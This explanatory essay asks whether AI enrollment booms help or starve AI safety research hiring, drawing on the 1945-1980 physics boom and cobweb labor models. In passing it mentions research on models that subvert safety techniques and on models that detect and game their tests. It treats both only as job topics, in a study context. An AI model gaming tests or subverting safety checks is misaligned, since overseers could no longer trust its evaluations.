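# Whether AI enrollment booms produce or starve safety research talent

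## How enrollment could raise or lower the number of safety researchers

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out when they do not. It recruits mainly from computer science and neighboring subjects, where enrollment has a history of booms and busts. A hype-driven boom is a rise in enrollment that owes more to publicity and expected rewards than to present job openings. Students who enter during one become available for work only after a completion lag, about four years for a US bachelor's degree and five to six for a doctorate, and by then pay and openings may have reversed. (Economists call the repeated overshoot and undershoot a cobweb cycle.)

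On one view, an enrollment boom produces safety researchers because it enlarges the pool from which safety employers recruit. If one computer science graduate in a thousand ends up in safety research, twice as many graduates should mean twice as many researchers. On the opposing view, a boom starves the field of researchers. The excitement that fills the courses also raises pay for capabilities work, which is research and engineering whose main aim is to make AI systems more able, so graduates who could have gone into safety go there instead. Companies also hire away the professors who would have taught the students and the senior researchers who would have mentored them. When the boom ends, the largest classes graduate just as the money for new jobs runs short.

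Both views could be right about different years. Much depends on whether a lack of suitable people or a lack of positions was limiting the number of safety researchers.

### The jobs in question

Alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is a typical alignment job at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. One sample project is to train language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques and see how well they succeed. The base salary is $315,000 to $340,000, and the company asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

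Evaluation, the testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities or unwanted behavior, also counts as safety research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests frontier models and publishes the results. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* runs models on tasks, checks the results for errors and writes them up for readers who include regulators, for $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Governments also employ evaluators but pay them much less. Most salary offers for the UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role, on a team that studies whether models can detect and game their tests, fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

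Oversight roles are jobs in government, standards bodies, auditors and companies that check AI developers or their systems. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises roles, including Technology Specialist, at the office that enforces the EU's AI Act. These specialists may build benchmarks, run evaluations of general-purpose models and investigate suspected breaches of the law. Much of the daily work resembles METR's, but the AI Office can demand documents from a developer, order corrective action and impose fines.

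Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* job is an example of capabilities work. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Sample projects include speeding up new attention mechanisms (the part of a model that relates words to one another) and spreading a training run over thousands of processors. The base salary is $340,000 to $425,000, and the minimum equals the maximum for alignment research at the same company.

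### Why people dispute the line between safety and capabilities

In principle, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone who is trying. High average performance is enough for a capabilities researcher, but a safety researcher has to establish how bad the worst case can be, and learns more from the 0.1% of tests that failed than from the 99.9% that passed.

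In practice, the results of safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a safety technique, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the safety training program MATS, said that "all safety work is capabilities work" in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026. Kidd reasoned that more people will pay for a model that reliably does what its users want, and their payments finance the next, more powerful model. Kidd was undecided on whether RLHF had sped up capabilities needlessly, since somebody else would probably have developed it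 soon afterward.

Some statistical evidence supports the overlap. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked it. On such a benchmark, a more capable model scores better whether or not anyone has worked on its safety. The correlation was strong for tests of alignment and truthfulness, weak for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and negative for sycophancy and weaponization risk. The result is therefore stronger evidence against some ways of measuring safety work than against the idea that safety work is a distinct kind of work.

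Employers also do not clearly separate safety work from capabilities work. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* would improve the scoring systems behind RLHF, and the company wants the role to produce "concrete improvements in both model capabilities and safety." Anthropic has also advertised for an engineer to lead its evaluation platform, whose results inform training decisions. Even the pre-training advertisement invites people who are working to align models with human values.

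Sorting jobs by their main aim puts a METR evaluator in safety and a pre-training engineer in capabilities, but a reward-model scientist could go in either group. Any count of safety researchers at a frontier lab therefore depends on how many such people it includes. This overlap also somewhat weakens both the view that an enrollment boom produces safety talent and the view that it starves the field, since some graduates who join capabilities teams will make models safer and some who go into safety research will make models more capable.

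### Routes in and how long they take

| Route | Time on the route | Time since starting a first degree |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree (US) | about 4 years | about 4 years |
| Master's degree | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Doctorate (US) | 5 to 6 years | 9 to 10 years |
| Fellowship | about 3 months, often 6 to 12 more | adds up to 15 months to another route |
| Mid-career move | from nothing to some months of retraining | 12 years or more where the employer wants eight years' experience |

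A bachelor's degree meets the formal requirement for Anthropic's alignment job but is seldom enough. Anthropic also wants significant engineering experience and some record of contributing to empirical AI research, which few people have at 22. Many newcomers get that record from a fellowship, a funded program in which they do safety research under a mentor. The largest, MATS, has a three-month main phase, and about three quarters of its fellows stay for another six months, or in some cases twelve. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that the median fellow is 27, about 20% have not finished a bachelor's degree, and about 15% already hold a doctorate. The AI Security Institute lists mentorship through MATS or a similar program as a useful signal for its research scientist posts, but does not require it.

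Mid-career moves work differently because people gained their experience in other jobs. METR (2026) sought an engineer to run the cloud systems behind its evaluations, asking for at least eight years of professional experience and listing familiarity with AI safety only among the "nice to haves." Someone who met that requirement in 2026 had started work by 2018 and so belongs to an earlier enrollment wave. Frontier labs also fill many safety positions from inside. MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the labs separate safety research from the job of building its results into products, and that they rely heavily on engineers they already employ for the building.

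How much each route contributes is uncertain. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about their attitudes to studies with human participants, and also recorded their education. Forty-one (44%) had finished a doctorate and 22 (24%) were working on one. The highest degree, finished or under way, was a master's for 17 (18%) and a bachelor's for 13 (14%).

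Those figures probably overstate the importance of a doctorate. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI's 2026 conference, and contacted those with some standing in research, such as a published paper or a senior post. Of the 93 participants, 66 were academics or students, seven worked in industry and two in government, so the sample includes few people from frontier labs. Only 32 named technical research as their primary area, while the rest named governance, social science or philosophy. The share of MATS fellows with a finished doctorate is about a third as high, although many of them are at an earlier stage and may still earn one.

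Students from a single enrollment boom reach safety employers at different times, depending on how long they study, and some arrive long after the enthusiasm has passed. Those who entered US universities in the fall of 2023, the first full admissions round after the release of ChatGPT, reach the job market in 2027 if they stop at a bachelor's degree, and in 2032 or 2033 if they go straight on to a doctorate.

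### An accounting rule for entrants

A simple rule keeps the possible effects of a boom apart:

**yearly entrants to safety = the smaller of (graduates × share with the needed skills × share who want safety work) and places**

The share who want safety work is measured among people who have the skills. The product in parentheses is the number of candidates. Mid-career movers add to that number in the year they become available, and compete for the same places. Places are the training positions and jobs in safety that employers and programs have the money and supervisors to fill in a year.

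In a hypothetical country, 50,000 people graduate in relevant subjects each year. 2% of them have the skills safety work needs, and 10% of those want to do it, which makes 100 candidates. If there are 300 places, all 100 get in. If a boom doubles the number of graduates to 100,000 and nothing else changes, there are 200 candidates. That is still fewer than the number of places, so the number of entrants also doubles to 200.

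Suppose instead that there are only 80 places. Before the boom, 80 of the 100 candidates get in, and after it, 80 of the 200 do. The extra 50,000 graduates only increase the number of candidates turned away, from 20 to 120.

In effect, the starvation view is that a boom also changes the other quantities. In the example with 300 places, if the boom doubles the number of graduates but raises capabilities pay so much that the share who want safety work drops from 10% to 4%, the number of candidates falls from 100 to 80, and fewer people enter safety research than before the boom. Higher pay could also draw away supervisors. In the example with 80 places, if losing supervisors cuts the places to 50, entrants fall to 50, however many people graduate.

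The safety share, the fraction of newly qualified people who take safety jobs, can be misleading here. In the case with 80 places, it halves from 0.16% to 0.08% even though nobody has lost interest in safety. We would expect the share to fall during a boom whenever places are full.

Most of the evidence from technical research suggests that the number of places has been the limit. People interviewed by MATS Research described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. Even organizations with funding limited their hiring, because a senior researcher can guide only so many newcomers before the quality of the work drops. Some larger organizations had supervisors to spare but a bureaucratic cap on headcount. Kidd also reported that applications to MATS were growing faster than the field. In government, the limit can be the budget. The European Commission expects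 about 40 openings at its AI Office over 2027, including jobs for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists, and it reserves the right to cut, delay or cancel them when the budget is settled.

Some posts stay empty because employers can't find suitable candidates. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a news report from 2025, described an office that had recruited 27 technology specialists the year before but still had not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Kidd likewise heard from hiring managers who had funds and a clear need but could not find people who met their bar. These vacancies can coexist with many rejected junior applicants because the posts require different levels of experience. The rule treats all places as alike, so it works better when applied separately to junior and senior posts. Candidates for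 senior posts are scarce, which is part of the reason there are few junior places.

The skills employers want can also change while students are still studying, which could change the share of graduates who have them. The organizations MATS Research interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to raise the value of judgment about what is worth investigating. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute already required applicants to be able to supervise AI agents and verify their work.

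### Number and quality

When places are full, a boom can change who enters but not how many people do. In the example with 80 places, employers took 80% of the candidates before the boom and 40% after it. If employers could rank candidates perfectly, the people they hired after the boom would be distinctly better, but if they chose at random, the average would stay the same.

Real hiring falls somewhere between these extremes, and perhaps not very near the perfect one. According to MATS Research, employers trust having worked with a candidate, or knowing a trusted colleague who has, far more than credentials, interviews or publications. Several employers found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Most of the additional applicants in a boom are strangers to the field, so employers can judge them least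 well, and some of the potential gain in quality is likely to be lost.

The quality of safety researchers can also fall while their number holds steady. If capabilities teams outbid safety employers for the 40 strongest of the 200 candidates, safety employers can still fill all 80 places, but with weaker candidates. Overcrowded courses could also lower quality by giving students less contact with teachers.

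Over a longer period, the quality of entrants also affects how many newcomers the field can take, because most supervisors come from earlier entrants. Suppose one in ten of a year's 80 entrants eventually becomes able to supervise four newcomers a year. That cohort then adds 32 places a year. If better selection raises the share to two in ten, the cohort adds 64, provided they stay in safety research long enough to supervise.

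## The physics boom and collapse, 1945 to 1980

The boom in American physics after the Second World War, which collapsed around 1970, is the best documented of its kind. Much of the evidence comes from David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science at MIT, who used degree records, university archives and the files of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), an umbrella body for physics societies.

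Between 1890 and 1941, the number of physics doctorates that US universities granted each year doubled about every 13 years. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, calculated that it doubled every 1.7 years from 1945 to 1951. That growth started from a wartime low. More than two million veterans entered higher education in these years, many through the GI Bill, and universities opened new graduate programs. The number of institutions granting physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

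The military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to *Cold War Classroom*, a set of lecture slides by Kaiser (2020). The slides also show that the boom drew on a narrower group of people than before. Women's share of physics bachelor's degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% in the 1950s, and their share of doctorates fell from 4% to 2%.

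Physics may have been less exceptional than the doubling time suggests. In June 1971, AIP director Koch reported in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970* that physics' share of US doctorates in natural science and engineering had stayed nearly constant, at about 11%, for more than 50 years, except during the war. Much of the boom was therefore part of a general expansion of science.

### "Two to three times" as many Soviet graduates

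People worried about a shortage of scientists well before anyone compared the number of American and Soviet degrees. Physics Today's *Scientific Manpower* (1951) already called the shortage nearly critical. The Soviet comparison expressed this worry as a number, and Kaiser uses that number's history to argue that physics enrollment behaved like a speculative bubble.

The economist Robert Shiller defines such a bubble as a period when investors' enthusiasm, more than any consistent estimate of real value, keeps prices high. Kaiser takes three steps from Shiller's account: hype, amplification and feedback. Hype is an exaggerated claim about what something is worth. In amplification, people with influence or a stake in the claim repeat it. In feedback, the resulting investment pushes the boom further and seems to confirm the original claim.

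The hype began with three long, careful studies of Soviet technical education, which Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard and Alexander Korol at MIT published between 1955 and 1961. Both were Russian expatriates at research centers with secret CIA funding. They warned that Soviet and American degrees were not equivalent, that standards at some Soviet institutions were doubtful, and that correspondence students, who mailed in their homework and had no laboratory work, swelled the totals. Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side, but DeWitt did, with a long appendix on their pitfalls. The figures seemed to show that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as the United States.

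Kaiser's slides suggest roughly how the ratio was calculated. The United States had three times as many full-time students in higher education as the Soviet Union. Adding part-time and correspondence students narrowed the American lead to four to three. But about 75% of the Soviet students were in scientific and technical subjects, compared with 25% of the Americans. Three times 75% is 2.25 and four times 25% is 1, so the Soviet Union led by a little over two to one in those subjects.

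The category behind the ratio was also misleading because it combined engineering with agriculture and health but left out mathematics and the natural sciences. When Kaiser removed agriculture and health and added science and mathematics, the Soviet lead shrank by a factor of ten. In physics alone, the United States led two to one in DeWitt's tables. Anyone with the book could have checked this.

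Newspapers and officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission repeated the ratio without the warnings. The ratio spread more widely after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The physicist I. I. Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the launch as a reason to train more scientists. Hans Bethe, a past president of the American Physical Society, quoted the ratio in radio talks. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaiser says Bethe kept the number in even though his typescript has penciled questions in the margin about where it came from and how anyone had computed it.

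The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 committed about $1 billion to education in fields that Congress considered important for defense. In its first four years the act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year. US universities had been granting about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined, so Kaiser describes the act as a 70% increase in the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences. That estimate is probably too high, because it compares new awards with completed degrees and because the act also supported area studies, such as the study of Soviet language and culture.

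The bubble account fits the boom better after 1957 than before. Growth was fastest from 1945 to 1951, before DeWitt's first book, so the Soviet ratio cannot explain that growth. Kaiser's international comparison supports the account for the later years. In the decade after Sputnik, Britain's physics doctorates grew only as fast as its doctorates in all subjects, so the American political response seems to have mattered more than the satellite itself.

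Physicists could find jobs in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Physics Today (2018) found that 44% of the display advertisements in its January 1958 issue were for jobs, and in 1963 the AIP's placement service had 514 openings for 449 registered job seekers. But *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1958, noted that employers sometimes "stockpiled" professionals they did not yet need. Still, students who chose physics around 1960 were responding to actual openings as well as publicity. They and their advisers wrongly expected the spending behind those openings to keep growing.

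### The collapse in jobs and degrees

The AIP ran a register at physics meetings to match job seekers with employers. The table combines Kaiser's figures with those for 1966 and the winter of 1970 from *Supply and Demand for Physicists*, an April 1970 article by Strassenburg, the head of the AIP's education and manpower division.

| Register | Job seekers | Openings | Seekers per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
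| 1963 | 449 | 514 | 0.9 |
| 1966 | 677 | 369 | 1.8 |
| 1968 | 989 | 253 | 3.9 |
| Winter 1970 | 1,347 | 121 | 11 |
| Spring 1970 | 1,010 | 63 | 16 |
| 1971 | 1,053 | 53 | 20 |

The job market certainly worsened, but the 20 to 1 ratio in the famous last row (1,053 people for 53 jobs) exaggerates the national shortage. Kaiser's notes trace the figures to the register of a single American Physical Society meeting in Washington, whereas those for the 1960s come from a different annual meeting. The register also became less representative as the market worsened. According to Strassenburg, new PhDs who would once have found work through other channels had started to register, while employers who once relied on the service could now fill their posts without it.

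Surveys of individuals show a less extreme but still bad picture. Koch reported an estimate that 4% of new physics PhDs were unemployed in January 1971. That February, the AIP followed up 537 people from the class of 1970 and found 321 in regular jobs, 181 in temporary postdoctoral posts and 35 out of work. Of those with regular jobs, 214 made extensive use of their physics training. Universities also seem to have used postdoctoral posts to hold people waiting for regular jobs. Strassenburg found that 28% of the 1967 graduates who answered a survey were in such posts, compared with 47% of the 1969 graduates. H. Richard Crane, who chaired the AIP's committee on physics and society, thought that about half of the latest PhDs had settled for stopgap work or for jobs that did not use their special training.

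Physics degrees fell later than jobs because doctorates take years to finish. Most of the 1970 class had spent four to six years in graduate school, so the record class of 1971 would mostly have entered between 1965 and 1967, when, by Koch's account, physicists were still in demand. New graduate enrollment fell by about 20% in 1970. By 1980, annual physics doctorates had fallen 47% from their 1971 peak, compared with 8% across all subjects.

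Koch found that the collapse hit nuclear and particle physics hardest, while acoustics and optics, which were closer to applications, seemed to have no employment problem in 1970. Industrial employers also criticized how graduates were trained. At a meeting of 70 of the AIP's corporate associates in September 1969, 93% agreed that doctoral training was "strong but narrow," and all agreed that supervisors taught their students to look down on applied research. Some of the surplus was thus a mismatch between the physicists universities had trained and those companies wanted.

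### Defense cuts, the draft and the recession

Commonly cited causes of the collapse include defense cuts and a weak economy, which eliminated jobs, and the end of draft deferments, which reduced the number of students.

Federal research money was the most important for jobs, in Koch's judgment. More than half of all physicists worked mainly in research and development, and Washington paid for most of it. By 1969 the Defense Department's own auditors had concluded that it was getting a poor return on basic research at universities. Protesters against the Vietnam War also objected to military money on campus. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum adds the success of the Apollo program, which made large research budgets seem less necessary, according to Harris (2014), in *Scientific booms and busts*, a review of Teitelbaum's book *Falling Behind?*

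A slowdown in funding was enough to do great damage, because new physicists depended on growth in the number of posts. Crane put the number of working PhD physicists at 15,000 to 16,000, most of them young. Koch found that the supply had been growing by about 8% a year. If the number of posts grew at the same rate, there would be roughly 1,200 new ones a year. If the total stopped growing, those openings would disappear even if no physicist lost a job. Few physicists were near retirement, so there would be little replacement hiring either. Universities were producing more than 1,400 PhDs a year.

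The draft affected the supply of physicists. Kaiser dates the end of deferments to 1967 for undergraduates and 1969 for graduate students. Strassenburg described an effect on graduate study as early as 1968, when the share of physics bachelor's graduates planning to enter graduate school fell from 55% to 44% in a year. By spring 1969 the draft had called 12.5% of first- and second-year physics graduate students, although some could finish the academic year first. The draft helps explain why fewer people earned physics doctorates in the 1970s, but it cannot explain the loss of job openings. On its own, it would have improved the job prospects of those who remained.

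The job market for physicists had worsened before the recession. In 1968 there were almost four registered job seekers for each opening. A healthy economy might still have absorbed many of the surplus physicists, since physicists had often moved into teaching or industry when research posts were scarce. Koch thought the crisis was so abrupt because teaching, federal research and industrial jobs all became scarce at once.

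Comparison with other subjects gives a rough idea of how much of the fall was specific to physics. Annual doctorates fell by 47% in physics, 42% in mathematics and 39% in history. Historians had no comparable defense funding to lose, yet one of their meetings around that time had 2,481 applicants for 188 positions. Defense cuts can therefore account for only part of the fall in physics, and the general contraction of the universities probably caused much of the rest.

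### What happened to the interpretation of quantum mechanics

Fast growth may also change which questions researchers in a field consider worth asking. Kaiser tested this on quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. The theory gives only the probabilities of different experimental results, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what this implies, including whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. These questions had little practical value, because a physicist can calculate how an atom behaves without settling them.

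Before the war, American teachers regarded questions about the meaning of quantum theory as part of the subject. J. Robert Oppenheimer devoted nearly 20% of the lecture notes for his well-known Berkeley course to them, and Caltech examiners put them to doctoral students. By 1953 a Caltech student was complaining that the effort spent on paradoxes had been "of no use in the exam." *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) shows that textbooks changed as well by comparing two written by former members of Oppenheimer's group. David Bohm's 1951 book spent 190 pages on concepts and background before introducing the theory's central equation, while Leonard Schiff's 1949 book introduced it on page 21 and included plenty of problems to calculate. Schiff's became the standard text, and Bohm's went out of print in the United States for decades. Politics may have contributed, since Bohm lost a post at Princeton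 after refusing to name names to a congressional committee.

To see whether crowding was responsible, Kaiser collected lecture notes from first-year graduate courses of the 1950s and measured how much of each dealt with interpretation. He took class sizes from grade sheets and university records, or estimated them from the number of doctorates the department granted four and five years later. The courses he classed as philosophical averaged 12.7 students, and interpretation took up 12.8% of the material. The courses he classed as pragmatic averaged 39.3 students, and interpretation took up 2.6%.

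That is a large difference, but it comes from few courses. The chapter cites notes from about nine, and in the lecture Kaiser advised taking the figures with "grains of salt." Class size is also hard to separate from the type of department. Three of the teachers Kaiser counts as philosophical worked at Duke, Nebraska and Minnesota, while the pragmatic examples come from departments such as Chicago, Cornell and Caltech. Faculty at the leading research departments might have preferred to teach calculation even in classes of a dozen students.

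The second test compares textbooks over time. Kaiser and several assistants copied out all 6,261 homework problems from 33 graduate textbooks that American physicists published between 1949 and 1979, and classified each by whether it required a calculation or an answer in words. About 10% required answers in words while enrollment was rising, and the proportion climbed to almost 50% after the crash. With only about one new book a year, one or two unusual titles could shift the later figure considerably. But exams changed in the same direction. By September 1972, Stanford's entering class had shrunk from 37 to 16 in three years. On that month's comprehensive exam, 40% of the problems required short answers or essays, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade.

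Kaiser also found evidence against other explanations. Physicists outside the United States were still working on the puzzles, so they had not been solved. War work had not made every physicist focus only on calculation. Lothar Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, taught a highly philosophical course at Duke in 1950. The style of a department's course also did not correlate with the jobs its students took. Comparisons between countries suggest that enrollment mattered too. British and Soviet textbooks had few discussion problems until student numbers fell. Textbooks from France, West Germany and Austria, which had no such surge in enrollment, kept their long chapters on interpretation, though those countries may also have had a stronger philosophical tradition. The evidence makes it likely that crowding contributed to the change, but does not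 show how much.

Enrollment pressure also affected research. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go a young theorist who worked on abstruse points in quantum field theory. The department chair had no complaint about the theorist's teaching or productivity, but the topic did not break down into thesis projects, and Berkeley had more than 200 graduate students who needed one.

Work on the interpretation of quantum mechanics revived somewhat during the bust. Stanford started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics" in 1972. According to Physics Today, Kaiser argues in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* that the crash turned physicists back toward curiosity-driven theory and eventually led to advances in quantum information science. If so, a smaller field with less money produced valuable work that the boom had discouraged. Jobs were still scarce, however. In January 1975, only one of Physics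 Today's 116 display advertisements was for a job.

Kaiser does not think teaching was worse overall during the boom years. Later editions of Schiff's book gave new graduate students problems that would have stumped leading physicists a decade or two earlier. Students became better at calculating and spent less time on what the calculations meant.

### How far the comparison with safety research goes

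Safety research is sometimes like quantum foundations in that a booming field can neglect it while making money. But a student who wanted to work on foundations in 1955 had few courses, few willing supervisors and almost no employers, while one who wants to work on AI safety today can apply to frontier labs, nonprofits and government institutes, some of which pay very well. Safety research therefore does not need a bust to free people for it, and a boom could create more jobs by bringing these employers more money. The physics record gives little reason to think that a downturn would help safety research as it may have helped foundations. Physicists could work on interpreting quantum mechanics with a pencil and a temporary post, whereas much safety work needs computing power and access to advanced models.

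The Berkeley case is more worrying for safety research because supervision was the deciding factor. A mentor with many newcomers has a reason to choose questions that divide into small projects with visible results, and this reason is probably stronger because most fellowships are short. The pressure should be weaker than it was at Berkeley as long as programs turn applicants away when their mentors can't take more people. Programs that expanded to match demand would repeat Berkeley's experience more closely.

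Safety research looks more like physics as a whole in its dependence on growth. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 25% in a year and loses 3% of its people to retirement and other careers. It hires 280 people that year. If its budget stays flat instead, it hires 30, so about nine out of ten openings for newcomers disappear even without a budget cut.

Separate sources of funding could soften such a fall. Physicists had three kinds of employer but still struggled to find jobs in 1970, because all three ran short of money at the same time. Safety posts in government or at a nonprofit with independent donors might survive a slump in the AI industry. Safety posts at a frontier lab depend on the same revenue and investment as its capabilities work, and donations from people whose wealth is in AI companies depend on that money too.

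## How economists explained the cycle, 1959 to 2004

During the Cold War boom, more than a decade before the physics job market collapsed, economists began to model the supply of scientists and engineers. They mostly studied engineers, because a bachelor's degree is enough for an engineering job and good enrollment records go back to the late 1940s. Their models show how pay and the size of graduating classes affect each other over time. This interaction largely determines whether a boom increases or reduces the supply of safety researchers.

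### Shortages that last while demand grows

In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, a RAND Corporation study, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958) asked whether the United States had a shortage of scientists and engineers, and in what sense a market can have a shortage. In a simple market, employers who can't fill their jobs raise pay until they can, and the shortage disappears. Arrow and Capron (1959) argued in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* that this takes time, because employers are slow to notice that their salaries are too low, workers are slow to respond to better offers, and new engineers need years of training. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay doesn't catch up. They called this a dynamic shortage and considered it a normal part of how markets adjust.

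Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked markets. The central assumption is:

**yearly rise in pay = k × (jobs on offer − people available)**

Here k measures how quickly employers raise pay when they have vacancies. Suppose that employers want 1,000 more engineers every year at any given salary, that a $1,000 raise narrows the shortage by 500 people, and that employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every 500 vacancies. The shortage then grows from zero to 1,000 vacancies and stays there, while pay climbs by $2,000 a year. If employers responded to vacancies faster, they would have fewer of them, but pay would eventually rise at the same rate.

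Arrow also showed that pay usually rises in every linked market, including those where demand has not grown, because employers and workers can substitute one specialty for another. A boom in capabilities work should therefore raise the pay safety employers have to offer, even if none of them wants to expand.

Despite public alarm about a shortage of engineers in the United States in the 1950s, economists at the time found little sign of a classic shortage in data on wages, employment and graduates, according to Kuehn and Salzman's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2018). Engineers' pay fell relative to other workers' between 1946 and 1952, and began to recover in 1953.

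The dynamic shortage explains why complaints of a shortage can last for years, but not why a surplus would follow. In a single market of this kind, pay rises to the level where supply meets demand and stops there.

### Freeman's cobweb model

Richard Freeman, an economist at Harvard, explained the surplus by the years between enrollment and graduation. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, updated a model from a 1971 book. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, a master's thesis, sets out its equations:

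**first-year engineering students = a₁ × engineers' starting pay − a₂ × pay in other professions + a₃ × last year's first-year students**

**engineers' starting pay = c₁ × R&D spending + c₂ × output of durable goods − c₀ × size of the latest graduating class**

The letters stand for positive numbers that Freeman estimated from the data. When R&D spending rises, employers raise starting pay and more students choose engineering. About four years later a large class graduates, starting pay falls, and fewer students enroll.

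The 1971 version, which covered 1948 to 1967, also included the number of male first-year students and the number of veterans among them. Its equations accounted for about 90% of the variation in enrollment and pay. Freeman dropped the number of veterans when he extended the data to 1972 because it had turned out not to matter.

Syverson re-estimated both versions. The 1976 results held up almost completely, but the 1971 results did not, perhaps because records from the first postwar years were poor. R&D spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in starting pay. That figure may overstate the influence of spending, since two series that both rise for decades will correlate closely whether or not one causes the other.

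Syverson then fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1984 and compared its output with actual enrollment.

| Year | Actual first-year engineering students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 30,100 | 37,863 |
| 1957 | 78,757 | 79,566 |
| 1965 | 79,872 | 83,717 |
| 1973 | 51,925 | 59,251 |
| 1982 | 115,303 | 106,976 |
| 1986 | 99,238 | 96,067 |

The model fits the data well, but a good fit was easier to achieve because the model was estimated on the same years, except for 1985 and 1986. Even so, it placed the last peak in 1984, two years late, and understated both the fall in enrollment in the early 1970s and the rise in the early 1980s.

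Population growth explains little of these swings. The number of 18-year-old men was still rising when engineering enrollment fell in the early 1970s, and it had started to shrink before enrollment peaked in 1982. When Syverson added total first-year college enrollment to the model, it made almost no difference. The booms happened mainly because a larger share of students chose engineering.

### When the cycles die out

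Whether a cobweb cycle fades or grows depends on two slopes. In the simplest version, one period is the time it takes to train a graduate:

**pay now = A − b × graduates now**

**graduates next period = c + d × pay now**

The demand slope, b, is the fall in pay that each additional graduate causes. The supply slope, d, is the number of additional graduates that each unit of pay attracts. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

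**graduates next period = (c + dA) − bd × graduates now**

The number of graduates stops changing when it reaches (c + dA) ÷ (1 + bd). If it starts above or below that level, the distance changes sign each period and is multiplied by bd:

**next period's distance = −bd × this period's distance**

The swings therefore die out if b × d is below 1, repeat forever if it equals 1, and grow if it is above 1 until something outside the model stops them.

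Economists usually measure such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. The cycle fades if the elasticity of supply is smaller than the elasticity of demand. Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, reviewed estimates for professions including physics, engineering and law. In these estimates, the number of entrants in a single year usually changed by less than 1% for each 1% change in pay. For demand, Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015), in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, assumed a range of 1.3 to 4 for computer scientists, which they considered plausible but did not measure. With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 1.3, the ratio of supply to demand would be about 0.77, so the swings would fade.

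Freeman likewise concluded that engineering cycles were damped and that supply would greatly overshoot only after a large shock. Physics had such a shock around 1970.

The response to pay is much larger over many years, because a lasting rise in pay keeps drawing people from other subjects. Freeman put long-run supply elasticities at 3 to 4. If students made that whole adjustment at once, the cycles could grow instead of fading. Spreading it over several classes gives pay time to change.

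### A worked example with a safety sector

In a simple example, each period lasts four years, pay (in arbitrary units) is 100 − graduates (in thousands), and the next period's graduates are 10 + 0.8 × pay. Both start at 50 and stay there until a boom in demand raises pay to 118 − graduates. Every 1,000 extra graduates lower pay by 1 unit, which lowers the next period's graduates by 800, so each swing is four fifths as large as the one before.

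The example now includes an invented safety sector, which none of these economists modeled. Safety pay stays at 50, every candidate gets a place, and the share of graduates who choose safety is 2% × (50 ÷ market pay).

| Period | Graduates | Market pay | Safety share | Entrants to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 50,000 | 50 | 2.00% | 1,000 |
| First of the boom | 50,000 | 68 | 1.47% | 735 |
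| Second | 64,400 | 53.6 | 1.87% | 1,201 |
| Third | 52,900 | 65.1 | 1.54% | 812 |
| Fourth | 62,100 | 55.9 | 1.79% | 1,111 |
| Long run | 58,000 | 60 | 1.67% | 967 |

The boom makes it harder for safety employers to hire at first, and easier later. Pay rises immediately, but the first class to graduate during the boom enrolled before it began, so safety employers face stronger competition for the same number of people. Four years later, there are many more graduates and market pay has fallen most of the way back.

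The measured effect would be a fall of 26% in the first period and a rise of 20% in the second. Over all four periods, or 16 years, about 3,860 people enter safety instead of 4,000, so the effect is mostly on when people enter rather than how many do.

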